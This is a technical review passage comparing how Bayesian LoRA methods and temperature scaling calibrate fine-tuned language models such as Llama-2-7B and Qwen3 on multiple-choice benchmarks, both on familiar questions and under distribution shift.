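| BoolQ | 2 | 9,427 | 3,270 |

Yang and colleagues used the public validation splits as their test sets. For ARC-Challenge, this meant 299 questions instead of 1,172, so the ECE is noisy.

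The test was run in two ways. In the first, models were trained on all the training questions for 5,000 steps, with no validation data. In the second, a fifth of the training questions were held back to choose when to stop training and to fit a temperature. On ARC-Challenge, holding questions back lowered the accuracy of standard LoRA from 66.3% to 64.9%.

Standard LoRA is extremely overconfident on the smallest dataset. After 5,000 steps on WinoGrande-small, Llama-2-7B had an accuracy of 67.4% and an ECE of 31.2 points. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was the sum of the two, 98.6%, even though it got a third of the questions wrong. Its NLL was 3.15, compared with 0.69 for assigning 50% to each option. With four questions per step, each training question had been used about 31 times. Overconfidence after this much repetition fits the mechanism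 that Guo and colleagues proposed for image classifiers.

### How the methods obtain a distribution over weights

Laplace-LoRA centres its Gaussian on the trained LoRA matrices, known as the adapter. The covariance, which sets how far each weight may vary, is

$$\Sigma = (F + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the model's predictions change when the weights change, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the prior. For 6 million weights, $F$ would have 36 trillion entries, so Yang and colleagues treat each layer separately and approximate its part of $F$ by a product of two smaller matrices. They also test a version that takes less computation because it covers only the output layer. They can choose $\lambda$ from the training data alone, so the method works without a validation set.

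BLoB (Bayesian low-rank adaptation by backpropagation) learns the distribution during fine-tuning. It keeps one fixed value for each entry of the LoRA matrix $B$, but gives each entry of $A$ a mean and a standard deviation. With the means in a matrix $M$, the standard deviations in $\Omega$ and fresh Gaussian noise in $E$, one draw of the layer's weights is

$$W = W_0 + B\,(M + \Omega \circ E),$$

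where $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. Training adjusts $B$, $M$ and $\Omega$ together. The loss rewards a good fit to the training answers and penalises distance from a prior. Without this penalty, the standard deviations would tend to shrink towards zero, because noise usually makes the fit worse.

Training-free Bayesianization adds noise to a trained adapter (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*). A single number sets the amount of noise in every layer. A binary search looks for the largest value that changes the NLL on a reference dataset, usually the training set, by no more than a small tolerance such as 0.3%. The matrix $B$ stretches some directions more than others, so the method first divides the noise in each direction by the corresponding stretch. After $B$ is applied, the noise is equally large in every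 direction the adapter can reach. Shi and colleagues average ten draws per question, as BLoB does.

Monte Carlo dropout requires almost no change to ordinary training. Dropout, a common technique, sets a random share of a layer's inputs to zero at each training step, here 10% of the adapter's inputs. Researchers normally switch it off for testing, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs each question through the model ten times and averages the probabilities. Setting an input to zero has the same effect as setting the weights that multiply it to zero, so each run amounts to a random draw of the weights. The dropout rate fixes the spread of these draws in advance, whereas the other three methods fit the spread to data.

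### Results for Llama-2-7B

Lin and colleagues compare eight other methods with their own, which generates both LoRA matrices from smaller random matrices. The table gives the ECE of the main methods in percentage points, with the average over the six datasets in the last column. "WG" stands for WinoGrande.

| Method | WG-small | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | WG-medium | OpenBookQA | BoolQ | Average |
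|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LoRA | 30.8 | 26.1 | 8.9 | 24.9 | 9.8 | 7.4 | 18.0 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 29.5 | 25.6 | 8.8 | 23.5 | 8.8 | 7.5 | 17.3 |
| Temperature scaling | 12.8 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| Laplace, output layer | 11.6 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| Laplace, all layers | 7.8 | 7.5 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| BLoB (10 draws) | 9.35 | 9.59 | 3.64 | 3.01 | 3.77 | 1.41 | 5.1 |
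| Lin and colleagues (4 draws) | 4.9 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

Temperature scaling lowers the average ECE from 18.0 to 6.4 points by adjusting one number. This is nearly nine tenths of the largest improvement in the table, a Bayesian method's reduction to 4.8. Monte Carlo dropout barely lowers the average, which suggests that adding randomness to the weights isn't enough unless the amount suits the model.

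Lin and colleagues emphasise WinoGrande-small, where their method's ECE is 84% lower than that of standard LoRA and 62% lower than that of temperature scaling. Their average advantage over temperature scaling comes entirely from this dataset, because both methods average 5.1 points on the other five. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling has the lowest ECE of any method, at 4.6 points, half that of their method.

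Their method does better on accuracy and NLL, with the highest accuracy on five of the six datasets and the lowest NLL on four. WinoGrande-small is again unusual. The method's NLL there is 0.79, worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving each option 50%. The ECE is only 4.9 points, so the likely cause is a few wrong answers with extreme confidence, which raise NLL a lot but ECE very little.

The ranking also depends on how researchers tune each method. In tests by Yang and colleagues on WinoGrande-small, Laplace-LoRA had an ECE of 2.1 points without a validation set and 7.8 with one. Lin and colleagues searched for better learning rates and weight decay for their own method. On WinoGrande-medium, the settings they chose raised accuracy from 74.3% to 76.3% and improved NLL from 0.62 to 0.53, but ECE rose from 3.0 to 7.9 points. Changing one method's settings can therefore change its ECE by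 more than the gaps between most methods in the table.

### Baselines carried over from the earlier paper

For six of the eight baselines, the accuracies, NLLs and standard deviations match the 2023 results of Yang and colleagues, as the ECEs do, so these are probably not new runs. The only exception is the accuracy of standard LoRA on WinoGrande-small, which Lin and colleagues give as 68.0% instead of 67.0%. Their row for temperature scaling still has 67.0%. Temperature scaling can't change a model's accuracy, so the two rows can't describe the same model. It is unclear whether Lin and colleagues reran BLoB and Bayes by Backprop, an older method that also learns a Gaussian over the weights.

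Lin and colleagues write that all the methods share the same data splits, compute budget and decoding settings. This can't be right if six baselines come from the earlier paper, because the two papers describe different setups.

| | Yang and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence from | Option letters | Option texts |
| Training questions | Four fifths of the training set | Official training set |
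| Test questions | Public validation sets | Official test sets where available |
| Training stops at | Highest validation accuracy of standard LoRA | Lowest validation NLL |
| Adapted layers | Query, value, output | Query, key, output |
| Label smoothing | None mentioned | 0.1 |

Several of these differences could favour the new method. If Lin and colleagues used the whole official training set, their model was trained on a quarter more questions than the baselines, which might explain part of its higher accuracy. Stopping at the lowest validation NLL avoids the late phase of training in which accuracy holds steady while confidence keeps rising. Label smoothing lowers the training target for the right answer to slightly below 100%, which discourages extreme confidence without any Bayesian method.

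One control run suggests that these differences matter less than they might. On OpenBookQA, Lin and colleagues trained a version of their method with almost all the randomness removed. Its ECE was 9.77 points and its accuracy 77.8%, compared with 9.80 points and 77.7% for the standard LoRA baseline. The changes they list concern only the randomness, so this run presumably kept the label smoothing, the read-out and the rest of their set-up. If so, the randomness explains the fall in ECE from 9.77 to 5.7 points. However, they describe this control only for OpenBookQA, not for WinoGrande-small, where they report the largest gain.

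### Is there anything left to learn from fine-tuning?

Samplawski and colleagues object to the datasets themselves. They measure headroom, their term for how much fine-tuning improves on the original model. Qwen3, a family of models from 2025, has almost no headroom on ARC-Challenge, where accuracy rises from 0.912 to 0.918. Their detailed results for the 8-billion-weight model give the fine-tuned accuracy as 0.912 rather than 0.918, with the same NLL as in the headroom comparison, so the true gain may be zero. They report similarly little headroom on ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and BoolQ. There is more on WinoGrande-small, where accuracy rises from 0.511 to 0.760.

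If the model learns almost nothing from fine-tuning, they argue, a Bayesian version of fine-tuning is mostly a compute-intensive way to recalibrate the model on familiar questions. Their figures support this. Before fine-tuning, the model's NLL on ARC-Challenge is 0.947. A fully calibrated model with 91.2% accuracy on four-option questions could not have an NLL above about 0.40. The model was therefore badly miscalibrated before fine-tuning, and a later improvement in its ECE would partly come from correcting that. The headroom figures do not apply to the older results, though, because Llama-2-7B is a much weaker model and may have had more to learn from the same questions.

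Samplawski and colleagues tested how much the Bayesian methods add by comparing them with temperature scaling on Qwen3 models of five sizes. The table gives some of their ARC-Challenge results, with accuracy in per cent and ECE in percentage points.

| Model size (billion weights) | Accuracy, standard LoRA | ECE, standard LoRA | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, BLoB | Brier score, temperature scaling | Brier score, BLoB |
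|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60.1 | 36.3 | 8.4 | 4.5 | 0.544 | 0.479 |
| 1.7 | 78.0 | 20.0 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 0.325 | 0.303 |
| 4 | 88.7 | 10.0 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 0.175 | 0.167 |
| 8 | 91.2 | 7.9 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.131 | 0.122 |
| 14 | 93.5 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 0.103 | 0.100 |

Temperature scaling has a lower ECE than BLoB at every size except the smallest, but BLoB has the better Brier score at all five sizes, as it does on ARC-Easy. On OpenBookQA, the dataset Samplawski and colleagues use to illustrate their argument, the two methods are nearly level on both measures. BLoB's advantage on the ARC datasets is small, and some of it comes from slightly higher accuracy, which temperature scaling can't improve. Still, the evidence that a simple baseline does just as well is stronger for ECE than for the proper scoring rules.

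Samplawski and colleagues also find that standard LoRA becomes better calibrated as the model grows. As with Gemini 3 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam, the likely reason is higher accuracy rather than lower confidence, since accuracy and ECE sum to 96–99 at every model size.

The other Bayesian methods do worse here than in the Llama-2 comparison. Training-free Bayesianization has an ECE of 22.4 points on ARC-Challenge for the smallest model and 4.5 for the largest, so it removes only part of the overconfidence. Its fixed tolerance may be too strict, since Shi and colleagues note that an overfitted adapter can usually take a larger one. Laplace-LoRA, which had the lowest average ECE in the Llama-2 table, has an ECE of 45.7 points for the largest model, with 90.1% accuracy. An overconfident model with that accuracy couldn't have an ECE above 9.9 points, so the method must have made the model far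 too underconfident. Samplawski and colleagues copied each method's settings from its original code, and settings chosen for Llama-2 may not suit Qwen3.

They advise anyone who mainly wants a well-calibrated classifier to collect a validation set and fit a temperature on it. Temperature scaling needs one pass through the model per question, while BLoB and training-free Bayesianization usually need ten. The advice assumes that labelled questions are available for validation.

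### What happens as the training set grows?

Defenders of Bayesian methods argue that they are meant for cases with little data. WinoGrande can test this directly because it has training sets of several sizes, each containing the smaller ones, and a single shared test set. Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on four of these sizes. ScalaBL, in the last row, is an earlier method by several of the same researchers. It resembles BLoB but puts the randomness in a short vector between $B$ and $A$. For a rank-8 adapter, this vector has only eight entries.

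| ECE in percentage points | 160 questions | 640 questions | 2,558 questions | 10,234 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LoRA | 26.4 | 22.7 | 17.0 | 5.3 |
| Temperature scaling | 13.2 | 12.6 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 17.7 | 18.9 | 9.9 | 2.3 |
| BLoB | 12.6 | 10.8 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| ScalaBL | 15.2 | 12.5 | 4.1 | 2.3 |

BLoB's advantage over standard LoRA shrinks from 13.8 points with 160 questions to 1.8 points with 10,234. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that all the methods converge as data grows and that the Bayesian ones are most useful when data is scarce. That fits the comparison with standard LoRA but not the one with temperature scaling, where BLoB's advantage is only 0.6 points with 160 questions and peaks at 3.7 points with 2,558.

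Temperature scaling also had an unusually large validation set. WinoGrande has no separate validation set, so Samplawski and colleagues built one from 30,164 questions that appear only in its largest training set. Someone with 160 training questions would not have 30,000 more for fitting a temperature, and if they did, they would train on them. Fitting one temperature takes far fewer examples, so a realistic validation set might do nearly as well. The remaining ECE of about 13 points suggests a different problem. The validation questions may differ from the test questions, or one temperature may be unable to correct an adapter that has memorised its training set.

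The smaller datasets in the table are also repeated more often during training. By default, Samplawski and colleagues train for 5,000 steps with four questions per step, whatever the size of the dataset, so the model sees each question about 125 times in the smallest set and about twice in the largest. Some of the overconfidence of standard LoRA on small datasets must come from this repetition, and stopping earlier might remove part of it without any drawback. The results show that Bayesian methods protect a model that has trained for too long on too little data, but it is less clear how much they would help a model that had stopped at the right time.

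BLoB can prevent very small models from learning at all. On the 160-question set, it gave Qwen3-0.6B an ECE of only 2.0 points, compared with 40.7 for standard LoRA. But the model's accuracy on these two-option questions was 50.2%, compared with 55.5% for standard LoRA, and its NLL of 0.694 was about what it would get by giving each option a 50% probability.

### Choosing which questions to label

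A model's uncertainty can also guide active learning, in which the model selects the unlabelled questions it would learn most from and people label only those. Samplawski and colleagues tested this on their own dataset, in which the model sees a plotted curve and chooses its formula from four options. Unlike ARC-Challenge, this task leaves plenty of room for improvement, since full fine-tuning raises accuracy from 67.3% to 96.6%.

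The experiment starts with ten random labelled questions. In each round, the researchers train a new adapter from scratch on the labelled questions, score 1,000 random unlabelled ones, add the ten with the highest scores to the training set and repeat. For models with a single set of weights, the score is the entropy $H$ of the predicted probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal. For the Bayesian methods, it is a measure called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement):

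$$\text{BALD} = H\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the list of probabilities from draw $i$ of the weights. Suppose two questions have two options each, and the average prediction is 50% for both. On one of them, every draw gives 50%. On the other, half the draws give 95% and half give 5%. The entropy of the average is 0.69 in both cases, so an entropy score can't tell them apart. BALD is 0 for the question on which the draws agree and 0.49 for the one on which they disagree. A question that every plausible model finds ambiguous may stay ambiguous after more training, but a label can settle a disagreement.

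In this experiment, all the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA had a better NLL than the methods with a single set of weights, including temperature scaling. ScalaBL did best, and training-free Bayesianization and ensembles of separately trained adapters also did well. BLoB was only about as good as Monte Carlo dropout, although BLoB has a far lower ECE in the standard test. Samplawski and colleagues suggest that ScalaBL's short random vector keeps it from overfitting a tiny training set, and that Laplace-LoRA can't estimate $F$ well from so few examples.

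This is better evidence for Bayesian methods than the standard test provides, because the methods must distinguish between questions instead of lowering confidence on all of them. But NLL could be better either because the method selected more useful questions or because averaging over weights gives better probabilities when training data is scarce, whichever questions it contains. Also training every method on randomly chosen questions would separate the two effects. The rule for choosing questions also differs between the groups, so part of the gap may come from using BALD instead of entropy.

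## What happens to calibration when the questions change?

A language model's ECE usually rises when the questions differ from its fine-tuning data, because its accuracy falls further than its confidence. Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on school science questions, loses 41 points of accuracy on law questions but only about 22 points of confidence. Temperature scaling and the Bayesian methods still reduce ECE, but every method in the main comparison has a worse NLL on law than assigning 25% to each of the four options.

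### Kinds of shift

Shifts differ in what changes between the fine-tuning questions and the test questions.

| Kind of shift | Fine-tuning questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | School science | Law |
| Difficulty | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
| Language | English | Swahili |
| Answer format | Lettered options | Open-ended answers |
| Input quality | Clear X-rays | Noisy X-rays |

Many tests change several of these at once. The law questions in MMLU differ in subject from the elementary school science questions in OpenBookQA, but they are also much harder. Finlay and colleagues train on mathematics and test on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on the factual questions of TriviaQA and SimpleQA, so both the subject and the kind of answer change. If ECE rises in such a test, it is hard to tell which change caused it.

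Some shifts also affect the confidence figure directly. Going from four options to two raises the lowest possible confidence from 25% to 50%. Translating a question often increases the number of tokens, which flattens the probabilities if the read-out divides by token count. Either change can alter ECE even if the model's knowledge covers the new questions just as well as the old ones.

Finally, whether a question is unfamiliar depends on which data it is compared with. A law question is unlike anything in OpenBookQA, but the model may have read thousands of pages of law during pre-training.

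### Why does ECE rise?

A model's ECE can't be smaller than the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy. Write $w_m$ for the share of answers in bin $m$. The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m w_m\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr| \;\ge\; \Bigl|\sum_m w_m\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)\Bigr| = \bigl|\text{accuracy} - \text{average confidence}\bigr|.$$

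ECE is at least the gap between average confidence and accuracy, whatever the number of bins, so a model with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 60% has an ECE of at least 35 points. ECE equals this gap if the model is overconfident in every bin, as fine-tuned models often are. If this holds before and after a shift, the rise in ECE is the fall in accuracy minus the fall in average confidence.

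Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with standard LoRA on OpenBookQA for 5,000 steps, then tested it on six other datasets, four of them from MMLU. The last column below is the sum of the accuracy and ECE they report, which equals the model's average confidence if it was overconfident at every confidence level.

| Test questions | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | Implied average confidence (%) |
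|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 78.7 | 16.1 | 94.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.7 | 15.8 | 93.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 67.9 | 22.2 | 90.1 |
| Health | 48.3 | 34.2 | 82.5 |
| Computer science | 42.0 | 34.2 | 76.2 |
| Engineering | 41.2 | 38.4 | 79.6 |
| Law | 37.4 | 35.2 | 72.6 |

The model becomes less confident on the harder sets, but not by enough to match its lower accuracy. This is unsurprising, because fine-tuning penalises confident mistakes only on the training questions, so a model can have a low loss and still be miscalibrated on law questions.

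Calibration doesn't get worse on a new dataset if the questions are no harder for the model. On ARC-Easy, accuracy is only a point lower than on OpenBookQA, and ECE hardly changes.

Training for too long can harm calibration more than a distribution shift does. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on ARC-Challenge for 5,000 steps, and the model had an ECE of 31.0 points and an accuracy of 66.3% on other ARC-Challenge questions. The model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA did better on the same questions, with an ECE of 22.2 points and an accuracy of 67.9%. The first model had seen each of its training questions about 18 times, compared with about four times for the second.

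ECE can also fall under shift. Suppose a model has 80% confidence in every answer and gets 90% right, which gives an ECE of 10 points. If its accuracy drops to 80% on harder questions and its confidence stays the same, its ECE drops to zero. A method that makes a model too cautious on familiar questions can therefore look robust on unfamiliar ones, even if the model's confidence doesn't respond to the shift.

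### From school science to law

Lin and colleagues use the same seven test sets to compare their method, Bayesian-LoRA, with earlier ones. All the models are versions of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on OpenBookQA. The table gives ECE in percentage points.

| Method | OpenBookQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Computer science | Engineering | Law | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LoRA | 9.8 | 15.8 | 22.2 | 34.2 | 38.4 | 35.2 | 34.2 |
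| Temperature scaling | 7.2 | 6.3 | 9.4 | 16.4 | 16.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
| BLoB | 3.8 | 5.5 | 9.6 | 12.6 | 22.3 | 25.3 | 16.4 |
| Laplace, all layers | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.5 | 14.5 | 12.8 | 23.9 | 17.6 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 5.7 | 5.2 | 8.1 | 11.1 | 20.4 | 16.5 | 12.9 |

Bayesian-LoRA has the lowest ECE on computer science, law and health, and Laplace-LoRA has the lowest on engineering and both ARC sets. Averaged over the four MMLU subjects, ECE is 15.2 points for Bayesian-LoRA, 17.2 for Laplace-LoRA, 18.2 for temperature scaling and 19.2 for BLoB. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number on OpenBookQA, is only 3 points behind the best method. That gap is smaller than the standard deviation of its own results across runs, which is 4.6 to 6.0 points on these subjects.

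The methods' ranking on OpenBookQA is a poor predictor of their ranking on MMLU. BLoB nearly matches the best method on OpenBookQA but has the worst average of the four corrections on MMLU, while Bayesian-LoRA moves from third to first.

The row for standard LoRA combines results from two models. Its ECE of 9.8 on OpenBookQA matches that of a model that Yang and colleagues selected using validation questions. Its values on the other six sets match those of their 5,000-step model, which had an ECE of 16.1 on OpenBookQA. For that model, ECE increases by 6 points from OpenBookQA to ARC-Challenge, about half the 12-point increase in the table.

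The temperature-scaling row and the shifted results for standard LoRA have different accuracies on engineering (44.4% and 41.2%), so they come from different models. The gap between the two rows therefore doesn't measure how much temperature scaling helps.

Laplace-LoRA's lead on engineering also depends on which model is tested. Yang and colleagues report an ECE of 25.5 points on engineering for their 5,000-step model, twice the 12.8 in the table and worse than Bayesian-LoRA's 20.4. The 12.8 figure probably comes from a second test they ran on the model selected with validation questions. On law, the choice of model makes little difference (24.7 and 23.9 points).

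The table above omits the version of Laplace-LoRA that covers only the output layer, because its published NLL figures for engineering conflict. Lin and colleagues report an ECE of 39.7 points and an NLL of 1.27. Yang and colleagues report the same ECE but an NLL of 2.18, close to the 2.19 of standard LoRA.

The reported run-to-run variation is also hard to interpret. The standard deviation for Laplace-LoRA is 0.0 on every shifted set, so each result probably comes from a single run. For Bayesian-LoRA, it is at most 0.1 points over three seeds, compared with 0.4 to 2.1 for BLoB. Three separately trained models would rarely produce such similar results, so the seeds may have changed only part of the procedure.

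### Would equal probabilities do better?

A simple baseline that neither paper includes helps to judge how good these results are. It gives each of the four options a probability of 25%, which yields an NLL of 1.386. If we keep the answers that a method picked and set the confidence in each to 25%, all the answers fall into one bin, so the baseline's ECE is the difference between the method's accuracy and 25%.

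The table applies this to Bayesian-LoRA, the method with the lowest average ECE on the MMLU subjects.

| Subject | Accuracy (%) | Reported ECE | ECE at 25% confidence | Reported NLL | NLL at 25% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 46.3 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 1.22 | 1.39 |
| Engineering | 37.5 | 20.4 | 12.5 | 1.26 | 1.39 |
| Law | 37.9 | 16.5 | 12.9 | 1.42 | 1.39 |
| Health | 50.6 | 12.9 | 25.6 | 1.20 | 1.39 |

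On law, the baseline of equal probabilities for every option beats all nine methods on both measures. The lowest NLL that Lin and colleagues report for any method on that subject is 1.42, which is worse than the baseline's. "Best under shift" therefore means only that a method has a smaller error than its competitors.

On health, the method is far better than the baseline, with half the ECE and a clearly lower NLL. The same is true of computer science. Standard LoRA does much worse, with an NLL of at least 1.90 on all four subjects.

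On engineering, the baseline has the better ECE but the worse NLL. A second baseline helps to explain this. It gives every chosen answer a confidence equal to the method's accuracy on that subject and splits the rest equally among the other three options. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't separate likely answers from unlikely ones. Its NLL on engineering would be 1.35, worse than Bayesian-LoRA's 1.26, so Bayesian-LoRA's probabilities contain information about the engineering questions even though they are badly overconfident. On law, the second baseline also has an NLL of 1.35, but Bayesian-LoRA does worse, with 1.42.

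Using the second baseline requires first measuring accuracy on the new subject with labelled questions. The 25% baseline needs no labelled questions, so it is a reasonable minimum standard for any method said to be calibrated under shift.

### Why can a fitted temperature fail on another dataset?

A temperature corrects the average relationship between logits and accuracy on the questions used to fit it, so it will be wrong for new questions if that relationship is different for them.

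Take two-option questions on which the model's preferred option always leads the other by a logit gap $d$, and the model is right with probability $a$. Its confidence at temperature $T$ is $1/(1 + e^{-d/T})$. Setting this equal to $a$ gives the temperature that calibrates the model:

$$T = \frac{d}{\ln\bigl(a/(1-a)\bigr)}.$$

Suppose the gap is 4 on familiar questions and 3 on unfamiliar ones, and accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. The numbers are invented.

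| Questions | Logit gap | Accuracy | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 1.82 | Best T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 4 | 90% | 98% | 90% | 1.82 |
| Unfamiliar | 3 | 60% | 95% | 84% | 7.40 |

The temperature of 1.82, fitted on the familiar questions, calibrates the model perfectly on them. On the unfamiliar questions, it reduces the ECE only from 35 points to 24. The same temperature would calibrate the model perfectly on both sets only if the logit gap shrank in proportion to the log-odds of being right, ln(a/(1 − a)), but here the log-odds fall by more than four fifths and the gap by only a quarter.

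A temperature can also be too high. If a tester fitted a temperature of 7.4 on the unfamiliar questions and used it on the familiar ones, the model's confidence on the familiar questions would be 63%, which is 27 points below its accuracy.

Bayesian methods are supposed to avoid this problem by adjusting each question separately. An approximation that Yang and colleagues tested for Laplace-LoRA makes the idea concrete. It replaces the random draws by dividing each logit by

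$$\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8} v},$$

where $v$ is the variance of that logit across plausible settings of the adapter weights. A variance of 1 divides the logit by 1.18, and a variance of 10 divides it by 2.22. The variance thus acts roughly like a temperature that is higher for questions on which the plausible settings disagree. Yang and colleagues found that random draws can work better, because the approximation ignores correlations between logits.

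This helps under shift only if the settings disagree more on unfamiliar questions, and they may not disagree enough. The posterior covers only the adapter, while the seven billion original weights stay fixed. The posterior can therefore represent doubt about what the model should have learned from OpenBookQA, but not about what it learned about law in pre-training. This might explain why Laplace-LoRA does no better than temperature scaling on law.

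An earlier study of smaller networks, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019), compared common methods on data that included images with increasing amounts of blur, noise and other damage. Calibration got worse as the damage increased. Temperature scaling worked well on undamaged images but fell behind as the shift grew. Deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, were generally the most robust.

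### Do newer models show the same pattern?

Results for Qwen3 models partly reverse the 2019 ranking. Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned several sizes of Qwen3 on OpenBookQA and tested them on biology, computer science, chemistry, mathematics and physics questions from MMLU-Redux, a version of MMLU with many known errors corrected. Each cell in the table shows the ECE on OpenBookQA, followed by the average ECE over the five subjects.

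| Method | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LoRA | 20.9 → 30.6 | 10.5 → 23.7 | 7.3 → 25.7 | 5.6 → 21.8 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 17.5 → 26.0 | 10.0 → 23.3 | 6.2 → 23.2 | 5.7 → 19.2 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.6 → 14.2 | 4.2 → 13.9 | 3.9 → 11.6 | 3.3 → 12.6 |
| BLoB | 5.2 → 13.7 | 4.6 → 16.7 | 3.4 → 14.8 | 3.3 → 14.9 |
| ScalaBL | 4.6 → 14.8 | 4.4 → 14.3 | 2.8 → 11.6 | 2.6 → 14.1 |
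| Training-free Bayesianization | 11.0 → 21.2 | 4.7 → 15.8 | 5.0 → 18.7 | 4.1 → 16.8 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 12.2 → 22.2 | 4.9 → 17.4 | 8.7 → 12.0 | 7.1 → 11.4 |

Average ECE rises under shift for every method. Small test sets inflate ECE, so the small subject test sets may explain some of the increase, but they can't explain the large gaps between methods on the same questions.

Temperature scaling transfers about as well as any Bayesian method. It is within 1.2 points of the lowest average at every size, and it beats BLoB at every size except the smallest. The proper scoring rules show the same pattern for the larger models. At 8 billion weights, the average NLL over the five subjects is 0.77 for temperature scaling, 0.80 for ScalaBL and 0.89 for BLoB. The average Brier score is 0.415 for temperature scaling and 0.436 for BLoB. On the familiar ARC questions, BLoB had the better Brier score at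 every size, so shift removes its advantage here instead of increasing it.

The method with the lower ECE varies by subject, which the averages don't show. For the same 8-billion-weight model, BLoB has the lower ECE on biology (5.0 points, compared with 8.2 for temperature scaling), where accuracy remains high. Temperature scaling does better on the other four subjects, where the model is wrong much more often. One would expect the opposite if BLoB's weight draws disagreed strongly on questions that are difficult for the model.

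The ensembles barely improve on standard LoRA. In the 2019 ensembles, each network started from its own random weights, so the networks could learn different functions. Here all ten adapters modify the same pre-trained model, so they probably share most of its mistakes, and averaging models that make the same mistake doesn't reduce confidence in it. Yang and colleagues also found little improvement with ensembles of three adapters on Llama-2-7B. Average ECE on the four MMLU subjects was 31.5 points for the ensembles and 35.5 for standard LoRA.

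Laplace-LoRA looks robust at the two larger sizes, but this may be because it is underconfident. On OpenBookQA, the 4-billion-weight model has an accuracy of 91.6% and an ECE of 8.7 points. Overconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most 8.4 points at that accuracy, so at least some of the model's confidences are probably too low. A fall in accuracy on harder questions would then bring accuracy closer to confidence.

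Calibration improves with model size much less on shifted questions than on familiar ones. From the smallest model to the largest in the table, standard LoRA's ECE falls by 73% on OpenBookQA, the familiar set, and by 29% on MMLU, the shifted one. If these models are overconfident throughout, the smallest one's average confidence falls by 20 points under shift while its accuracy falls by 30, and the 8-billion-parameter model's confidence falls by 9 points while its accuracy falls by 25.

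With standard LoRA, the 8-billion-weight model gets 58% of the mathematics questions and 57% of the physics questions right, but its NLLs are 1.64 and 1.69, worse than the 1.39 it would score by giving each answer a probability of 25%. Temperature scaling lowers the NLLs to 1.03 and 0.97, so a temperature fitted on school science can make the model's probabilities better than this baseline in another subject.

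### Is OpenBookQA to MMLU a good test of shift?

Samplawski and colleagues think these datasets don't properly test how an adapter behaves outside its training data. Most of them leave little room for improvement, so the results depend mainly on knowledge from pre-training. A model that answers a biology question after fine-tuning on OpenBookQA is probably using biology it learned in pre-training, and the adapter may have little to do with the answer.

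For the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on physics questions is between 55.7% and 57.5% for every method, but ECE on the same questions ranges from 12.1 to 31.9 points. The choice of method therefore has a large effect on confidence.

The objection weakens claims about Bayesian methods more than it weakens the test as a whole. Someone who fine-tunes a model on one subject and then lets people ask about others needs to know whether its confidence is reliable on those other subjects, wherever its knowledge comes from. But as on ARC-Challenge, ECE may fall partly because the method corrects overconfidence that the model had before fine-tuning. That would also explain why one temperature transfers so well, since the same correction would suit many subjects.

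Measuring the original model's ECE on the same MMLU questions would be a direct check. If it were about as high as standard LoRA's, fine-tuning would not be the cause of the miscalibration. The published comparison starts with the fine-tuned models, so it can't separate the two explanations.

### Changing only the image or the notation

Samplawski and colleagues propose tests in which the question and its right answer stay the same. The first uses SLAKE, a set of radiology images with questions such as whether the picture contains a liver. They used 1,681 yes/no questions to fine-tune an 8-billion-weight version of Qwen3 that accepts images. They added random noise to the brightness of every pixel in the test images, doubling its standard deviation at each step from 1 to 128 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). For each method, they trained four models and evaluated each ten times because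 the noise is random.

This design improves on a change of subject by isolating one kind of shift and showing how each method responds as the shift grows.

Accuracy fell sharply and NLL got worse for every method as the image noise increased. At the highest noise level, the researchers measured the entropy of the predictions on questions that the model got wrong. Standard LoRA had low entropy, so it remained confident in its wrong answers. BLoB, ScalaBL, training-free Bayesianization and Laplace-LoRA had much higher entropy, but temperature scaling was again competitive with them. An experiment with Google's Gemma 3 gave similar results.

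High entropy on wrong answers is only weak evidence of calibration, because a model that gave 50% to every answer, right or wrong, would have the highest possible entropy. Some of the difference between methods also exists before any noise is added. On clean images, standard LoRA has an ECE of 10.0 points, compared with 3.2 for temperature scaling and 4.9 for BLoB. It would be more informative to compare how far each method's confidence and accuracy fall as the noise grows. ECE at each noise level would show part of this, but the published plots show only accuracy, NLL and entropy.

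If the noise hides the liver completely, the best confidence a model can give depends on how often the answer to such questions is yes. A model can learn that frequency from the training questions without looking at any image. At the highest noise levels, the test may therefore measure whether a model falls back on sensible base rates.

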